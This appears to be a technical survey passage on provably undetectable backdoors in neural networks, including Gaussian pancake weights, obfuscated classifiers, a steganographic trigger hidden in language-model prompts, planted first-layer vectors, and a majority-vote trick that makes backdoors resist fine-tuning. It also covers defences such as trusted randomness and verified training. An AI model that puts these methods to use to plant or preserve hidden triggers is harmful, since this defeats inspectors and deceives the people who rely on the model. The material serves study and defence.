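The undetectability proof starts from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. A solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a vector of $r$ standard normal numbers and $z$ lies between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities. Either $z$ is uniformly random and has nothing to do with $y$, or

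$$z = \langle y, \omega\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

for a fixed secret vector $\omega$ of length $\gamma$ and a small normal error $e$ with standard deviation $\beta$. The solver has to say which. Without the reduction modulo 1, this would be a routine regression problem. With it, the solver sees only the fractional part of a quantity that typically ranges over many whole numbers.

Suppose that an inspector could tell backdoored models from honest ones. A CLWE solver could then use the inspector as follows:

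1. Keep only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to $\tfrac12$. If $z$ was unrelated to $y$, the remaining vectors are still normal. Otherwise they are pancakes with $\omega$ as the secret.
2. Pad each vector with independent normal numbers to length $d$, using the same randomly chosen positions every time.
3. Use the padded vectors as the $g_i$, and do the rest of the training honestly.
4. Give the model to the inspector, along with the training data and all the random values.

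Step 3 produces an honest model in one case and a backdoored model in the other, each with exactly the right distribution. Every step is efficient, so an inspector who could tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing could be used to solve CLWE efficiently.

Bruna and colleagues proved that such a solver would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for standard lattice problems. One of these is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer by at least some polynomial factor. The reduction is from the worst case, so anyone who can solve randomly generated CLWE problems can solve these lattice problems for every lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) replaces the quantum step with a classical one that goes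 through Learning With Errors, the discrete version of CLWE. This route is weaker in one respect, because it bases the hardness of $n$-dimensional Learning With Errors on lattices with only about $\sqrt{n}$ dimensions.

How hard the backdoor is to detect also depends on the thickness of the layers. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), pancakes stay hard to recognise for any number of samples if $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt{r}$ and the noise shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. A wider network therefore does not make the backdoor easier to find, even though each hidden unit gives the inspector one more sample. But if the noise is exponentially small, known lattice-reduction algorithms can detect the layers efficiently. The attacker therefore has to make the layers thin enough to flip nearly every input, but not exponentially thin. Both conditions are easily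 met, because the margin assumption only requires polynomially small errors.

### Why spectral tests fail

Many backdoor detectors use spectral methods, which compute the covariance matrix of a set of vectors and look for a direction in which the vectors vary unusually. An inspector might try this on the weight vectors $g_i$, hoping that the direction of the key stands out.

Slicing a bell curve finely and evenly hardly changes its overall spread. With only 10 non-zero entries in the key, the slices are about 0.16 apart on a curve with standard deviation 1. By the density formula, the variance along the key then differs from 1 by less than $10^{-300}$, which an inspector could not measure with any realistic number of units. Averages of higher powers, such as $t^4$, are almost as close to their normal values.

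Other methods built on averages have the same problem. Goldwasser and colleagues cite lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, a broad class of algorithms that learn about a distribution only by estimating averages. These algorithms need a superpolynomial amount of work to solve closely related problems. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as evidence that spectral methods and low-degree polynomial tests will fail here too.

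An inspector with unlimited time would eventually find the layers by trying every candidate direction at a fine enough resolution, so the backdoor is not statistically undetectable. Someone with the key can confirm the backdoor immediately by computing $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ for every unit.

### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar construction for a network whose hidden units use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, instead of a cosine. Honest training again draws the $g_i$ from a normal distribution and leaves them alone. The network averages its units and compares the result with a threshold $T$ that it learns from the data:

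$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(-T + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)\Big).$$

This time the attacker gives the weights slightly more variance in one secret direction. This direction is the key, a vector $\nu$ of length 1 with $r = d^{\alpha}$ non-zero entries, for some $\alpha$ below $\tfrac12$. The backdoored weights are normal with covariance $I + \theta\nu\nu^{\top}$, so their variance is $1 + \theta$ along $\nu$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. To activate the backdoor on an input, the attacker adds $\lambda\nu$ to it for some number $\lambda$.

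If $z$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $\max(0, z)$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40\,\sigma$, so the output rises with the variance at the input to the hidden units. Inputs have length 1, so an ordinary input gives $\sigma = 1$ and an average of about 0.40. If $\theta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $x$ is at right angles to the key, the variance of $\langle g_i, x + \lambda\nu\rangle$ is $1 + \lambda^2(1 + \theta) = 9$, and the average rises to about 1.20. The classification becomes positive once the average passes the threshold. The backdoor works only in this direction, so Snoogle could use it to get loans approved but not refused.

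Part of the increase comes from the input getting longer rather than from the key. Adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to both the input and the key would raise the average to about 0.89. A client who rescales every input to length 1 would remove this part of the effect.

Recognising the backdoored weights means detecting a sparse principal component, a direction of raised variance that involves only a few coordinates. Spectral tests fail here because the inspector has too few samples, one per unit. With as many units as input coordinates, even weights without a backdoor show a sample variance of up to about 4 in some direction by chance, which can mask a true variance of $1 + \theta$. With a hundred times as many units, chance produces a variance of at most about 1.21, so a direction with variance 2 would stand out. This backdoor therefore stays hidden only if the network is not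 too wide, whereas pancakes stay hidden at any width.

$\theta$ must also be small enough to hide the key, a condition the paper's sketch only loosely specifies. For example, if there are a million input coordinates, a million units and a key with 100 equal non-zero entries, setting $\theta = 1$ gives the weights attached to those 100 coordinates a variance of 1.01 rather than 1. An inspector can estimate each coordinate's variance with a typical error of 0.0014, so comparing the coordinates would expose the key. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.1 or less would defeat this test, but the sketch also requires $\lambda > 1/\theta$, so the trigger would have to be more than ten times as long as the input.

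The evidence that sparse components are hard to detect comes from the planted clique problem. In this problem, each pair of nodes in a random graph is linked with probability one half, and someone may also have linked all members of a secret group to one another. The task is to tell whether such a group exists. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) showed that a sufficiently good efficient detector of sparse components would refute this conjecture. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) extended the result to the covariance model used here, with bounds that match the best existing algorithms. Because the conjecture is about random graphs, this version lacks the worst-case support that CLWE gets from lattice problems.

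### Where the guarantees stop

Both proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random values. Most neural networks start from random weights, but gradient descent then changes all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive this. The hidden structure is also fragile, because adding random noise to the weights can blur its layers together.

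The proofs also need a known distribution to compare the weights against. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained models have no such baseline, because nobody can write down the distribution of their weights. In other work, Bogdanov and colleagues obtain guarantees for a large class of deep networks, but with a different kind of backdoor.

Every activated input differs from its original by exactly the key, so a customer who has one such pair can find the key by subtraction. A bank that has a pair can also compute the key's inner product with every $g_i$. If a thousand of these all lie within 0.01 of a half-integer, the bank has proof of tampering, since for honest weights and a given vector the chance of this is $0.02^{1000}$, or about $10^{-1699}$. White-box undetectability therefore protects the attacker only against inspectors who haven't seen such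 a pair. Collins and colleagues add that even without a pair, repeated use of the same key might leave a pattern in the bank's input logs.

### Trusted randomness

Preventing the trainer from manipulating the random draws stops this attack. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the client supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it was sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of which must be honest, generate it together.

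The trainer and client can generate randomness together using a coin-flipping protocol. The trainer picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. The client then announces its own string, and the trainer opens the commitment to reveal the first. They combine the two strings bit by bit with XOR and use a cryptographic generator to expand the result into the weights $g_i$. If either party chose its string at random, the combined string is random. The commitment prevents the trainer from choosing its string after seeing the client's.

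Public sources can play the same role. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a NIST beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, and suggests combining it with other sources so that only one needs to be sound. Combining sources is sensible because NIST once standardised a random number generator, Dual EC DRBG, that turned out to contain a backdoor.

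Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, instead derive the seed from the training data. The trainer hashes every example, hashes the results together with a 32-bit number of the trainer's choice, and uses the output to generate the initial weights. A verifier with the data can repeat the calculation. The trainer can still try about four billion seeds for a given dataset, but that is far too few to find one whose weights happen to form pancakes. They chose this method because statistical checks of whether initial weights look random are too loose to stop a cheating trainer. No efficient check could be strict enough to detect pancakes.

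The client also needs assurance that the trainer used the agreed weights and did the rest of the training correctly. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, provide this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing the data or weights. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Their protocol uses public random bits to fix the order of the training data. To stop the attack described here, these bits would also have to determine the initial weights. The protocol does not protect against poisoned training data.

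Methods that need less computation check only samples of the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, regard zero-knowledge proofs of training as usually too slow to be practical. In their system, the trainer records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, and the system checks a random selection of updates by replaying them. They tested it on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 1.19 times as long. The verifier holds the complete initial state, but that alone would not stop a trainer from supplying pancake weights, which look random to the verifier too. To prevent this, the verifier must generate the initial state or see that it came from a trusted seed.

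The same applies to the method in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), in which the client has other cloud providers repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and compares the results. If the providers all start from the attacker's random weights, their results will match the attacker's. The design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) avoids this problem because trusted hardware initialises the model before an untrusted graphics processor does most of the computation.

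All of this requires planning before training begins. Someone who only downloads a finished model had no part in the random draws and can't tell from the weights whether those draws were honest. The downloader could check this if the publisher used a public beacon and released a proof of the whole training run. Without such a record, repeating the training from the published starting weights doesn't show how the publisher chose them. Verified fine-tuning doesn't help either, because it certifies only the changes made to the downloaded model, not the model itself.

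## Extending the guarantees to deep networks and language models

The white-box proofs for random hidden weights do not carry over to ordinary deep networks, because gradient descent changes every weight and nobody can describe the distribution of the results. If an attacker draws the starting weights from the Gaussian pancakes distribution and then trains the whole network normally, the finished model is still indistinguishable from an honest one. Training is efficient, so anyone who could tell the finished models apart could also tell the starting weights apart by training networks from them. But nothing guarantees that the key still flips the model's answers after training has changed every weight. If the attacker instead edits the weights after training, the backdoor works, but there is no known distribution for the edited weights to match.

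Kalavasis and colleagues let the attacker edit the network after training, and assume that honest trainers obfuscate their networks as a final step. Bogdanov and colleagues hide the backdoor in a random first layer, which stays fixed while training changes the rest of the network.

### Training followed by obfuscation

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. It must meet two conditions:

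- The rewritten circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

For example, "$x$ and ($y$ or $z$)" always has the same value as "($x$ and $y$) or ($x$ and $z$)". The first formula takes two gates and the second takes three, so we add an idle gate to the first. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently work out which of the two circuits we started with.

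This is weaker than ideal obfuscation, which would reveal nothing about a program beyond its answers. Barak and colleagues, who introduced the indistinguishability version in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can achieve the ideal for every program.

In the honest procedure that Kalavasis and colleagues assume, the trainer

1. trains a network $f$ by any method, with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1,
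2. converts it into a Boolean circuit $C$ that reads the first $k$ binary digits of each input coordinate,
3. obfuscates the circuit, and
4. converts the result back into a neural network.

The conversions introduce a small error. Suppose $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any input coordinate. The circuit's output is then within $L/2^k$ of the network's. With $L = 1000$ and $k = 20$, the error is less than 0.001.

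The attacker follows the same procedure but edits the circuit between steps 2 and 3. Step 1 allows any training method, so this attack applies to deep networks, unlike the constructions with one hidden layer.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might obfuscate its models for honest reasons, to protect its designs and training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code. But this motive partly depends on ideal obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation only ensures that the released network leaks no more than any other circuit of the same size and function would, which could still be more than its answers reveal.

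### A check that may be impossible to pass

The obfuscator's guarantee does not apply directly to a backdoor, because it covers only equivalent circuits, and the honest and backdoored circuits disagree on activated inputs. Adding a signature check to the circuit before obfuscating it is not enough for a proof. Every message has a valid signature, so the two circuits still disagree on some inputs. The attacker needs a check that, as far as any inspector can tell, may be impossible for any input to pass.

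Kalavasis and colleagues first consider using a logic formula. An input would activate the backdoor if it contained values that make the formula true, while the honest version would contain a formula that no values can satisfy. Telling the two kinds of formula apart is hard in the worst case, but undetectability has to hold against every efficient test, and a test with the right values built in can easily recognize any particular satisfiable formula. The attacker therefore needs a way to generate problems that are hard on average.

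A cryptographic generator, PRG, that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits provides this. The attacker picks a seed $s^*$ and stores $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ in the circuit, but not $s^*$ itself. Let $x_C$ be the leading digits of the input, and split the trailing digits into two parts, $x_P$ and $x_S$. The backdoored circuit is

$$\tilde C(x) = \begin{cases} \hat C(x_C) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(x_P) = \mathrm{PRG}(s^*) \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, x_C, x_S) \text{ accepts,} \\ C(x_C) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

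where $\hat C$ gives whatever output the attacker wants. In a classifier it can simply return a constant.

The proof that no efficient inspector notices the backdoor starts by replacing the stored value $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ with a truly random string of $2\lambda$ bits. An efficient inspector who noticed this change could break the generator. The generator can produce at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the random string is almost certainly not one of them. With $\lambda = 128$, the chance that it is one is at most $3 \times 10^{-39}$. When it is not, no input can pass the check, so the circuit agrees with $C$ everywhere. The obfuscator then hides which of the two circuits it was given, provided they are the same size, which may require adding idle gates to the honest circuit.

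The attacker activates an input by overwriting its trailing digits with the seed $s^*$ and a signature of the leading digits. If the first $k'$ digits of every coordinate stay the same, no coordinate changes by more than $2^{-k'}$. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, so they use one bit in about 0.43% of the values in the earlier example image. A customer could copy the seed, since it is the same in every activated input. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable because the customer can't sign a new input.

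### Hiding the seed in a prompt

A language model takes text as input, and text has no trailing digits to overwrite, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that hides a bit string in a prompt and an inverse that recovers it. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. The delivered model applies the inverse to every prompt, and the malicious model answers if the hidden string passes the seed check. After obfuscation, the combined model is white-box undetectable relative to an honest model obfuscated the same way.

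Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate the idea of a steganographic function with spelling, but do not build one. Each word that has a common typo can carry one bit, 0 for the correct spelling and 1 for the typo. Hiding a random 128-bit seed this way takes 128 such words and misspells about 64 of them, since about half the bits are 1. A reader would notice, and Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a second language model could correct the typos before the prompt reaches the first. They expect attackers to adapt to such defences.

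The language-model version also omits the signature, because it is unclear which part of a prompt the attacker should sign. Anyone who can read the seed from one activated prompt can hide it in others. The backdoored circuit contains two language models, so an honest trainer would have to pad a single model to the same size for the comparison to hold.

### Why nobody can afford it

Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical. Converting a language model to a circuit would already make it very large. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes more than 300 gates. A model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word), so its circuit would have over 300 billion gates. The obfuscator then enlarges the circuit by a factor that is polynomial but enormous in practice, and the result must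 be converted back into a neural network, gate by gate.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They suggest trying the heuristic obfuscation that software companies use, which needs less computation, but their proof would not apply to it. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models, but did not achieve full white-box undetectability.

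### Planting a vector in the first layer

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues needs no obfuscation and takes hardly more computation than honest training. It applies to deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $\mathbf A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Its entries are independent standard normal numbers, and training does not change them.
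- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, so that the distance between two outputs is always within fixed factors of the distance between the corresponding inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random first layer of this kind is a sensible way to shrink an input, because it approximately preserves the distances between data points.

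The backdoor key is a vector $\mathbf z$ whose $n$ entries are all $1$ or $-1$. With an honest matrix, each entry of $\mathbf{Az}$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. The attacker arranges for every entry to be at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size, for some tiny $\kappa$. Since

$$\mathbf A(\mathbf x + \mathbf z) = \mathbf{Ax} + \mathbf{Az} \approx \mathbf{Ax},$$

adding the key to any input leaves the output of the first layer almost unchanged, and with it the output of the whole network.

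Honest matrices also have such vectors, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. For small $\kappa$, a given $\mathbf z$ meets the condition for all $m$ rows with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. There are $2^n$ candidates, so the expected number of solutions is about $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$, which stays above 1 until $\kappa$ falls to about $2^{-n/m}$. The best efficient algorithm known to Bogdanov and colleagues only reaches a $\kappa$ of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, solutions exist down to about $10^{-30}$, but the algorithm only reaches about 0.1. An efficient algorithm that got far below that could be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

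The attacker avoids the search by choosing $\mathbf z$ first and fitting the matrix to it. For each row, they draw a number $b$ from a normal distribution with variance $n$, restricted to the range from $-\kappa\sqrt n$ to $\kappa\sqrt n$. They also draw an ordinary normal vector $\mathbf g$ and set the row to

$$\mathbf a = \mathbf g - \frac{\langle \mathbf g, \mathbf z\rangle - b}{n}\,\mathbf z.$$

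Because $\langle \mathbf z, \mathbf z\rangle = n$, the inner product of this row with $\mathbf z$ is exactly $b$. The rest of the training proceeds as the client asked.

### How close the two distributions are

One might think that the planted matrix has exactly the honest distribution, since each row is normal apart from one condition on a randomly chosen vector. This isn't quite true. Choosing $\mathbf z$ first favours matrices with many solutions, and a matrix with twice as many is twice as likely to come out. If $N$ is the number of solutions that an honest matrix has, the total variation distance satisfies

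$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{\frac12 \ln\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}}.$$

If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the right-hand side would be zero. Most of the proof shows that $N$ varies little when $\kappa$ is around $2^{-n/m}$. The resulting distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Later training steps cannot increase this distance, because they are the same for both kinds of matrix.

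An inspector can get almost this much from a simple test that sums the squares of all the entries. For an honest model, the sum averages $mn$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2mn}$. In a backdoored model, each planted row has almost no length in the direction of $\mathbf z$, which lowers the average by about $m$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the shift is only 0.07 standard deviations. An inspector who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, would guess right about 51.4% of the time.

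Cryptographers require the inspector's advantage to be much smaller because small advantages add up across models. If a vendor had backdoored either all of its 1,000 models or none of them, an inspector who pooled the results from all 1,000 would be right about 87% of the time.

### What the key-holder gains

This key makes different inputs look alike to the model, so Snoogle cannot use it to get a refused loan approved. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors flip the output with a small change to the input, whereas this one allows changes to the input that barely affect the output. It therefore falls outside the definition with Activate, which requires the answer to change. The key-holder can add a multiple of $\mathbf z$ to an image, changing every pixel considerably, and a system that compares the network's outputs would still treat the result as a near copy of the original. Bogdanov and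 colleagues warn that such pairs could cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. As with the pancakes, a customer can recover the key by subtraction, so this backdoor is also replicable.

The conditions on the later layers ensure that outsiders can't do the same. If a later layer mapped distant points to the same point, someone could look for colliding inputs there and ignore the first layer. The conditions exclude ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero, but allow leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small slope $\alpha$ instead. They also exclude layers that reduce the number of dimensions, such as the last layer of a typical classifier.

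Suppose the network has $d$ layers, and that within each layer after the first, the greatest stretching of any direction is at most $\gamma$ times the least. The strength of the backdoor, meaning how much closer the key-holder can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can, is then at least of the order of

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{d-1} \times \frac{2^{n/m}}{m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\sqrt n}$$

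for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem requires $m$ to grow at least as fast as some power of $n$, but more slowly than $n$ itself. Each extra layer weakens the guarantee by a factor of $\gamma/\alpha$, or at least 100 at the common default slope of 0.01. The compression ratio $n/m$ easily makes up for this. For the image with 150,528 values, taking $m = 388$, ten layers, $\gamma = 2$ and $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ gives a strength of around $10^{89}$, ignoring constant factors.

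Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could use the same mechanism to prove ownership of a model. The trainer reveals $\mathbf z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output on $\mathbf z$ as on the all-zeros input. Revealing $\mathbf z$ gives away the key, so this works only once, unless the trainer instead uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know $\mathbf z$ without revealing it.

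### Preliminary experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture what the picture shows. Its frozen first layer reduces 784 values to 256, and a penalty during training keeps the later layers from stretching some directions much more than others. A linear classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer to leave room for the trigger. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another ankle boot.

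The experiment shows that a network can meet the conditions and still learn something useful, but the network is too small for the statistical guarantee to mean much. With $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, an inspector could sum the squares of the first layer's entries and correctly guess whether the network has a backdoor about 58% of the time.

They also tested how well an outsider could match the key-holder on single layers with 100 inputs. With $m = 10$, the planted vector produced an output of length $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best result from three other methods was 0.03. With $m = 30$, the figures were $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ and 0.13. In both cases, the key-holder's output was hundreds of millions of times shorter. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, also failed to find the planted vector in tests with up to 50 inputs, as long as $\kappa$ was not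 too small.

The theorem does not cover these planted vectors because their values of $\kappa$ are far too small. With $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, it applies only down to about $2^{-10}$, or 0.001. A matrix generated without a backdoor would almost certainly have no vector as good as the planted one, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that an efficient inspector could not, but they have no proof.

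### The constructions side by side

The first three rows of this table describe the backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues, the next two describe those by Kalavasis and colleagues, and the last describes the one by Bogdanov and colleagues.

| Backdoor | Who cannot detect it | Honest training | Assumption | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Efficient testers who can only query the model | Any | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
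| Gaussian pancakes | Efficient inspectors with all the weights | Random Fourier Features | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | One hidden layer of cosine units |
| Sparse direction of raised variance | Efficient inspectors with all the weights | Random hidden layer that is not too wide | Sparse components are hard to detect, supported by the planted clique conjecture | One hidden layer of ReLU units |
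| Obfuscated classifier | Efficient inspectors with all the weights | Any, followed by obfuscation | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Lipschitz neural networks |
| Obfuscated language model | Efficient inspectors with all the weights | Any, followed by obfuscation | The same, plus a steganographic function | Language models |
| Planted vector | Inspectors with unlimited time, apart from an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Any that keeps a random, compressing first layer | None for undetectability; hard worst-case lattice problems for the key-holder's advantage | Deep feedforward networks with bi-Lipschitz later layers and whole-number inputs |

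### The assumptions in December 2026

Nobody has proved any of these hardness assumptions, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 might seem to threaten all of them. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerns the worst-case time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. In its usual form, it states that for formulas with $n$ variables and at most three terms per clause, this takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

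The refutation means the exponent can grow more slowly than $n$, but the running time can still be far from polynomial. For example, an algorithm that took $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps would refute the hypothesis and still need about $10^{31}$ steps for 1,024 variables. Most of the assumptions in the table rule out only polynomial-time attacks, so they are compatible with such an algorithm.

Translating a cryptographic problem into a formula also makes it much larger. To recover a 128-bit seed this way, an attacker needs roughly one variable for each gate in the generator's circuit, which can easily mean 30,000 variables. The same hypothetical algorithm would then need about $2^{2000}$ steps, far more than trying all $2^{128}$ seeds. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability, by contrast, would prove that P = NP and that one-way functions don't exist, but whether there is such an algorithm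 remains an open question.

Some constructions need more than security against polynomial-time attacks. Bogdanov and colleagues have a version with $m = 1$ whose strength is close to $2^n$. It requires that lattice problems resist attacks that take $2^{n^c}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. The best-known constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation rely on similar assumptions about other problems. The refutation doesn't contradict these assumptions either, because $c$ can be small.

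On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices. According to Martin, a panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the lowest security level of the new encryption standards. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure than those in the standards. The proofs for the pancakes and the planted vector start from general lattices, which have no special structure.

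Obfuscation is more vulnerable. Jain, Lin and Sahai's 2022 construction makes three assumptions, one of which concerns elliptic curves with a pairing, an operation that combines two points on the curve into an element of a finite field. Computing discrete logarithms efficiently on these curves would break that assumption, and a large quantum computer could do so. kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum had found a subexponential algorithm for conventional computers. This changes little for obfuscation, because an attacker can already use the pairing to move the problem into a finite field, where subexponential algorithms have existed for decades.

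The unnamed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December are harder to judge. Alspach (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* that the companies found them while testing unreleased models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods but plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. If the weaknesses include an efficient attack on curves with pairings, the 2022 construction of obfuscation would lose its proof of security. This would remove the guarantee that inspectors can't find a backdoor, but it would not automatically give them a way to find one.

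Unlike the lattice assumptions, the planted clique conjecture is not supported by worst-case hardness, so a polynomial-time algorithm that works on random graphs would be enough to refute it. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not directly affect the conjecture, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. Researchers have long known how to find planted cliques in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is far below exponential time.

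The planted vector would remain statistically undetectable even if all these assumptions failed. However, an efficient algorithm for lattice problems could let anyone find pairs of inputs as good as the key-holder's, in which case the key would give no advantage.

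## What fine-tuning, pruning, noise and distillation do to these backdoors

A client who can't find a backdoor can still try to break it by changing the model. Common methods are to train the model further (fine-tuning), delete parts of it (pruning), add random noise to its weights, or train a new model to imitate its answers (distillation). Of these, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed only further training by gradient descent, but we can deduce much of what the others do from how the backdoors work.

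### Why the signature check receives no gradient

Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains a valid signature and 0 otherwise, and let $r(x)$ be the answer that the attacker has written into the input. The backdoored model then computes

$$\tilde h(x) = (1 - s(x))\,h(x) + s(x)\,r(x).$$

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the output. For a weight $v$ in the classifier and a weight $u$ in the verification circuit, these effects are

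$$\frac{\partial \tilde h}{\partial v} = (1 - s)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial v}, \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde h}{\partial u} = (r - h)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}.$$

On an input without a valid signature, $s = 0$, so the classifier learns exactly as it would without the circuit beside it. What happens to $u$ depends on the circuit's last unit. Suppose this unit combines $n$ yes-or-no checks $c_1, \dots, c_n$ by computing

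$$s = \max\Big(0,\; 2\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j - 2n + 1\Big).$$

If every check passes, $s = 1$. If one fails, the expression after the comma is $-1$, so $s = 0$. For an ordinary input that passes half of 256 checks by chance, the expression is $-255$. No small change in a weight raises this above zero, so $\partial s / \partial u = 0$ and the training step does not change $u$. The circuit therefore stays the same, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

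Goldwasser and colleagues give this argument informally and conclude that most natural versions of the signature backdoor are persistent. The client's choice of data makes no difference, because only an input with a valid signature would produce a gradient in the circuit, and finding one efficiently amounts to forgery. Adversarial training, in which the client searches for inputs that the model gets wrong and trains on those, fails to remove the backdoor for the same reason. The argument doesn't apply to a client who has obtained an activated input from one of Snoogle's customers.

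The attacker also has to choose a suitable last unit. A threshold or a ReLU blocks the gradient completely. A sigmoid, which is a smoothed threshold, would let through a gradient of around $10^{-111}$ at an input of $-255$, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero.

### Three copies and a majority vote

Goldwasser and colleagues then prove, more generally, that for any neural network $N$ of depth $d$, one can build a network $N'$ that computes the same function and that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss. The new network has depth $d + 1$, its size is at most a constant times that of $N$, and building it takes time proportional to the size of $N$.

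The construction places three copies of $N$ side by side, all reading the same input. If their outputs are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each 0 or 1, a final threshold unit outputs 1 when

$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac32.$$

The copies always agree, so the majority vote returns what $N$ would have returned. The proof then shows that no single weight matters:

- If the weight is inside one of the copies, changing it can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it.
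- If the weight is in the final unit, the votes are still all 0 or all 1, so their sum is 0 or 3. The threshold can move anywhere between these values without affecting the result. If the coefficient of one vote changes from 1 to $c$, three votes of 1 add up to $c + 2$, which stays above $\tfrac32$ as long as $c > -\tfrac12$.

Changing any one weight slightly has no effect on the outputs, so their gradient is zero, and by the chain rule so is the gradient of any loss computed from them. Estimating the gradient numerically doesn't help, because any one weight can change by almost $\tfrac32$ without altering an answer. Changing the same weight in two copies at once could alter the answer, but the gradient doesn't measure that effect.

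### How far the theorem reaches

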